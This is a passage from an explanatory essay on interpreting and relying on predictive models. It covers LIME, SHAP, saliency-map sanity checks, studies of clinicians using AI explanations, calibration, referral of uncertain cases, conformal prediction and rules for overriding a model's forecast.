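LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the black box, L is the squared error of g on the copies, π is the set of weights from step 3, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. CORELS minimizes a similar total to find a rule list, but it learns from real outcomes rather than from a black box's outputs, as LIME does. The copies are a random sample, so *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the explanation has its own margin of error. A bank can check this by running LIME several times on the same applicant.

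SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts with the model's average forecast and divides the difference between that and the applicant's forecast among her inputs. It uses a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings:

share of input i = sum over all S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ].

Here M is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the average forecast when only the inputs in S are known. SHAP reveals her facts one at a time, measures how much the forecast changes when input i is revealed, and averages that change over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive way of assigning shares that meets three conditions: the shares must sum to the forecast, a missing input must get nothing, and an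 input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more.

A saliency map colors the parts of an image that affect the output most. The basic version calculates the gradient, which is how much the score for a diagnosis would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Guided backpropagation does the same but discards negative values as it works back through the network. GradCAM uses the network's last image-processing layer instead of the pixels, so its maps are coarser.

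### What an explanation leaves out

Rudin argues that an explanation must sometimes be wrong, since a perfect one could replace the black box. Her argument applies to explanations that cover every case. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that perfect faithfulness would require a complete description of the model, and aim only to match the model near one case. A statement about a single case can be exactly true of the model, such as that an applicant's predicted risk falls to 18% when the bank reruns the record with one missed payment instead of two.

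But an explanation can be accurate and still leave out what the applicant needs to know. The table shows two invented models for a bank that refuses anyone with a risk above 20%.

| Applicant has | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| neither problem | 10% | 10% |
| missed payments only | 26% | 18% |
| heavy debts only | 26% | 18% |
| both problems | 26% | 26% |

Suppose an applicant has both problems, and SHAP compares her with an applicant who has neither. In Model 1, whichever problem SHAP reveals first adds 16 points and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average of 8. In Model 2, each problem always adds 8. SHAP therefore gives the same explanation for both models. It correctly identifies both problems, whereas changing one input at a time would miss them in Model 1. But paying off her debts would get her the loan under Model 2 and change nothing under Model 1.

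SHAP also needs a forecast for an applicant when some of her facts are unknown. Programs often fill the gaps with values from other people's records, as if the inputs were unrelated. If a bank records both missed payments and reminder letters, this creates applicants with no missed payments and three reminders. The black box was not trained on such applicants, because none exist, but its forecasts for them still affect the explanation.

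Saliency maps leave out even more, because they show which pixels matter but not how the network uses them. Rudin gives the example of a dog photo whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. She objects that researchers often show only the map for the correct answer, which makes both the map and the network look better than they are. She would call most such explanations summaries of the model's predictions.

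In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that explained the original network should change as this happens. The gradient and GradCAM maps did, but the guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network.

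*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the images. Its researchers made pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, because its maps highlighted the right object and differed from those of a random network. So a method that fails on one set of images may still be useful on others. However, the researchers knew which object mattered because they had built the task, whereas nobody has a correct map for a real X-ray. A hospital can repeat the randomization test with its own network and images, but only if the seller gives it access to the weights.

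### Finding faults before use

The evidence that these tools help developers is better than the evidence that they help doctors. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with LIME's.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
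|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The fault was easy to see in a picture, and there was no comparison group that simply looked at the photos twice. A second experiment used a more natural fault. A model that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" from the message headers. On web pages from elsewhere, its accuracy was only 57.3%. Removing many of these words lowered accuracy on the held-out posts to 88.6% but raised it on the web pages to 69.0%. Online workers with no training in machine learning also improved the bad model by marking words for deletion over three rounds, with different workers in each. A worker took an average of 3.6 minutes per round.

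This answers part of Rudin's criticism. An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still give a developer something to investigate. The developer can confirm any suspicion it raises with another test, which a doctor with a single patient usually can't do.

### What explanations do for users

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. They assessed two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, half of which came from models with a systematic bias. A random half of the participants also saw image explanations. Without a model, participants were right 73.0% of the time.

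| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models. The 95% interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations might have reversed more than half of the loss or made it worse. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the problem is that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

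Other medical studies found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The second increase was small enough that it could be due to chance. According to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, incorrect AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies.

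People can still misjudge a single output when they can read the model. In the first apartment-pricing experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people followed a visible two-input formula no more closely than a hidden eight-input one, although they would have done better to follow either every time. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced, people with no model gave the best estimates, followed by those with a hidden formula and then those with a visible one.

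This counts against interpretability as a safeguard at the moment of decision. The formula distracted people while they were pricing apartments, but the researchers had read it beforehand, noticed how much it added for a bathroom, and worked out that it would fail on these awkward apartments. A hospital should therefore have someone study a readable model before using it, and not count on busy doctors to do so later.

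Written explanations have had better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses helped less. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still chose it 63% to 80% of the time.

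Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without it. The step-by-step version was right on 16 of the 20 cases and the plain version on 15, which may account for some of the gain. The advantage of reasoning remained when they adjusted statistically for correct advice, but not when they compared only cases on which all the versions were right or all were wrong.

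People may work better with an AI if they learn the right answer after each case, and this may matter more than how the AI's output is presented. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When participants got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better when participants got both, but that result rests on 24 measurements and could be due to chance. No study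 had varied the feedback itself, so something else about those experiments might explain the difference.

Feedback has limits too. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests, and they may have assumed it had. In experiments with invented diseases and tissue samples, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that telling people the AI could be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the best kind of help depends on the task. Explanations written by a language model worked best for logic problems posed in words, but not for every task. A hospital therefore can't assume that an explanation that helped radiologists will help its emergency doctors.

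### Probabilities and referral

A calibrated probability is a simpler guide to single outputs. A doctor who sends home patients with a calibrated risk of 2% will be wrong about 2% of the time, whereas a yes-or-no answer for patients at 45% will be wrong about half the time. But calibration alone isn't enough. If 10% of all patients are ill, a model that gives everyone a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

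Calibration also fails when the disease becomes more or less common. Suppose a model is calibrated at a hospital where 10% of patients are ill, and then a second hospital, where 30% are ill, adopts it. If ill and healthy patients look the same at both hospitals, the odds of illness for any given set of symptoms are 3.9 times higher at the second. A patient there with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of about 49%.

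A hospital can use a model's probabilities to decide which cases go to a person, rather than showing the probabilities to doctors. Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays and predicts a risk below 5% or above 95% for 700 of them. The hospital could then send the other 300, whose predictions are less certain, to a person.

| Who decides | Errors in 700 confident cases | Errors in 300 unsure cases | Total |
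|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 14 | 90 | 104 |
| Radiologists | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Model, with unsure cases referred | 14 | 45 | 59 |

Referral beats both the model alone and the radiologists alone, and the radiologists read only 300 images. Referral works because the radiologists make fewer errors than the model on the cases the model finds hard. If they were wrong on 100 of those 300 images, referral would do harm, so the hospital has to measure their accuracy on the referred cases as well as overall. The Swedish breast-screening trial used a milder form of referral, in which the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images.

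The danger is that the model can be confidently wrong. If a new scanner raises the error rate on the confident cases from 2% to 12%, the model makes 84 errors that no radiologist sees, and total errors rise to 129. The number of referrals may stay the same, so the hospital may not notice. Radiologists can detect the problem by also reading a random sample of the confident cases. In a sample of 200, they should find about 4 errors in normal conditions and about 24 with the new scanner.

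### Lists with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 80% of the time. It works with any black box and doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Suppose a hospital wants such lists for patients whose breathing failure has exactly one of the three causes in Jabbour's study:

1. It sets aside nine past patients whom the model has not learned from. A real hospital would use hundreds.
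2. For each, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the true cause from 1. The results, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
3. It takes the score at position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70.
4. For a new patient, it lists every cause with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 30%.

If the model gives a patient an 85% chance of pneumonia, 10% of heart failure and 5% of lung disease, the list contains only pneumonia. If the chances are 45%, 40% and 15%, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure, so the doctor knows to order a test that can tell them apart.

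The guarantee holds because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to have the lowest score of the ten, the second lowest, and so on. The new score therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the true cause is on the list. The guarantee also holds for a poor model, but its lists are longer.

The 80% is an average over all patients. The lists could be right for 85% of patients under age 80, who make up four-fifths of the total, and only 60% of the rest (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80). The hospital can fix this by setting a separate cutoff for each age group, if it has enough records. The guarantee also doesn't cover the short lists alone, which doctors are most tempted to act on.

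It also fails when new patients differ from the ones in step 1. If a new scanner leads the model to give the true cause a probability below 30% in 35 of 100 cases, only 65% of the lists will include the true cause, and the lists may look no different from before. The hospital would have to keep comparing its lists with final diagnoses and reset the cutoff using recent patients when that percentage drops.

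### Confidence in language models' answers

A language model's confidence can mean either the probability it assigns to an answer or a figure it writes in the text. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) found that before the last stage of training, which makes the model more helpful in conversation, these probabilities matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions almost exactly. After that stage, they differed from its accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average.

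Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. They proposed choosing a confidence threshold t and telling the model that it will lose t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, the same weight that net benefit gives to a needless treatment. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Models can learn to decline questions more often. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini declined to answer 1% and got 75% wrong, while the later GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. The newer model gave slightly fewer right answers (22% against 24%), so a test that counted only right answers would have ranked it lower.

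Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a different approach in *Nature* in 2024. They ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies. Invented details tend to change from one answer to the next, so the method catches many of them, but it misses mistakes the model makes every time.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, and good calibration on exam questions may not hold for patients. A hospital that uses a 2026 model should therefore compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy on the hospital's own cases. If the model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and only 150 are right, doctors should read "90%" as 75%. The hospital needs to repeat the check after every update.

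Doctors may not use a confidence figure well even when it is accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists confidence signals among the things that help clinicians trust an AI to the right degree, but found that clinicians did so in only 11 of 57 studies. This is an argument for using confidence to refer cases automatically, which doesn't depend on how each doctor reacts to a number.

### The broken leg

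Sometimes a person knows something that isn't in the model's inputs. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. If a formula puts the chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight at 90%, but his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg, it would be unreasonable to stick with the formula.

The example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to verify and makes the outcome almost certain. It is also rare, and few formulas would include it. Most reasons for departing from a model are weaker. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed comparisons of clinicians with statistical formulas and concluded that clinicians find too many exceptions. When clinicians were free to overrule a formula, they replaced correct predictions with wrong ones more often than they corrected errors.

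People sometimes trust a model's wrong outputs and sometimes reject its correct ones. The clinicians in Jabbour's study relied too much on biased models. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that doctors looking for early cancer in the esophagus disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases, and that experienced doctors were especially reluctant to trust it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access to it gained only a small part of that advantage.

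### People and models together

Vaccaro and colleagues measured this loss across their 106 experiments using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

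| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who do little better than guessing when judging hotel reviews have no good way to choose which of the AI's answers to reject.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first one. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each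 step. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, which fits the case for referral. Unlike in the 2024 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

These averages probably understate what a doctor can add. When people and AI judge the same hotel review or photo of a bird, people have no chance to discover a decisive fact that the model lacks. A doctor may find one by asking questions and examining the patient. The results are strong evidence against letting people overrule a better model when both have the same facts.

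### When to override

Meehl's example can be turned into a rule. Let p be the model's probability and t the threshold at which the decision changes. Let k be how many times more common the new fact is among people with the outcome than among people without it. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = p/(1 − p) × k.

The fact justifies an override only if it moves the odds past t/(1 − t). The table shows how strong the fact has to be in four cases.

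| Model's forecast | Threshold | Strength the new fact needs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of going to the movies | 50% | 9 times as common among people who stay home |
| 2% risk, so no treatment | 10% | 5.4 times as common among the ill |
| 8% risk, so no treatment | 10% | 1.3 times as common among the ill |
| 27% risk of default, so no loan | 20% | 1.5 times as common among people who repay |

A broken leg easily passes the first test, but a slight cold doesn't. Doctors can seldom estimate k exactly, but a rough guess is often enough. Weak evidence can justify an override only when the forecast is close to the threshold.

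The formula works only if the model hasn't already used the fact, since otherwise the doctor counts it twice. The doctor can usually check this in a list of the model's inputs. Double counting is harder to judge when the model uses something closely related to the new fact. For example, if the new fact is low oxygen and the model already uses breathing rate, the forecast already includes part of the evidence that low oxygen provides.

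A faulty forecast needs a different response. If someone typed in the wrong age, the doctor should correct it and run the model again. If the patient is unlike those the model was trained on, as the three-bathroom apartment was unlike most apartments, the forecast p may be badly wrong. The case should then go to someone who makes their own estimate before seeing the model's.

A hospital can find out whether its doctors override well. Treating people whom the model would have left untreated raises net benefit if

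ill patients − healthy patients × t/(1 − t) > 0,

which is the same as saying that more than a share t of them are ill. Suppose t is 10% and doctors have treated 200 such patients. If 30 were ill, the overrides were worth about 11 true positives (30 − 170/9). If only 12 were, the overrides did as much harm as missing about 9 ill patients. For overrides in the other direction, where doctors decline to treat people the model flagged, fewer than 10% should turn out to be ill.

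A bank can run the same check on loans its officers approve against the model's advice, but not on those they refuse against it, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To find out, the bank could approve a small random sample of these refusals and see how many borrowers default. If the bank's threshold for refusing a loan is a 20% chance of default, the officers' refusals are justified if more than 20% of those borrowers default. Fifty loans would give only a rough answer, since a true default rate of 20% could easily produce anywhere from 5 to 15 defaults.
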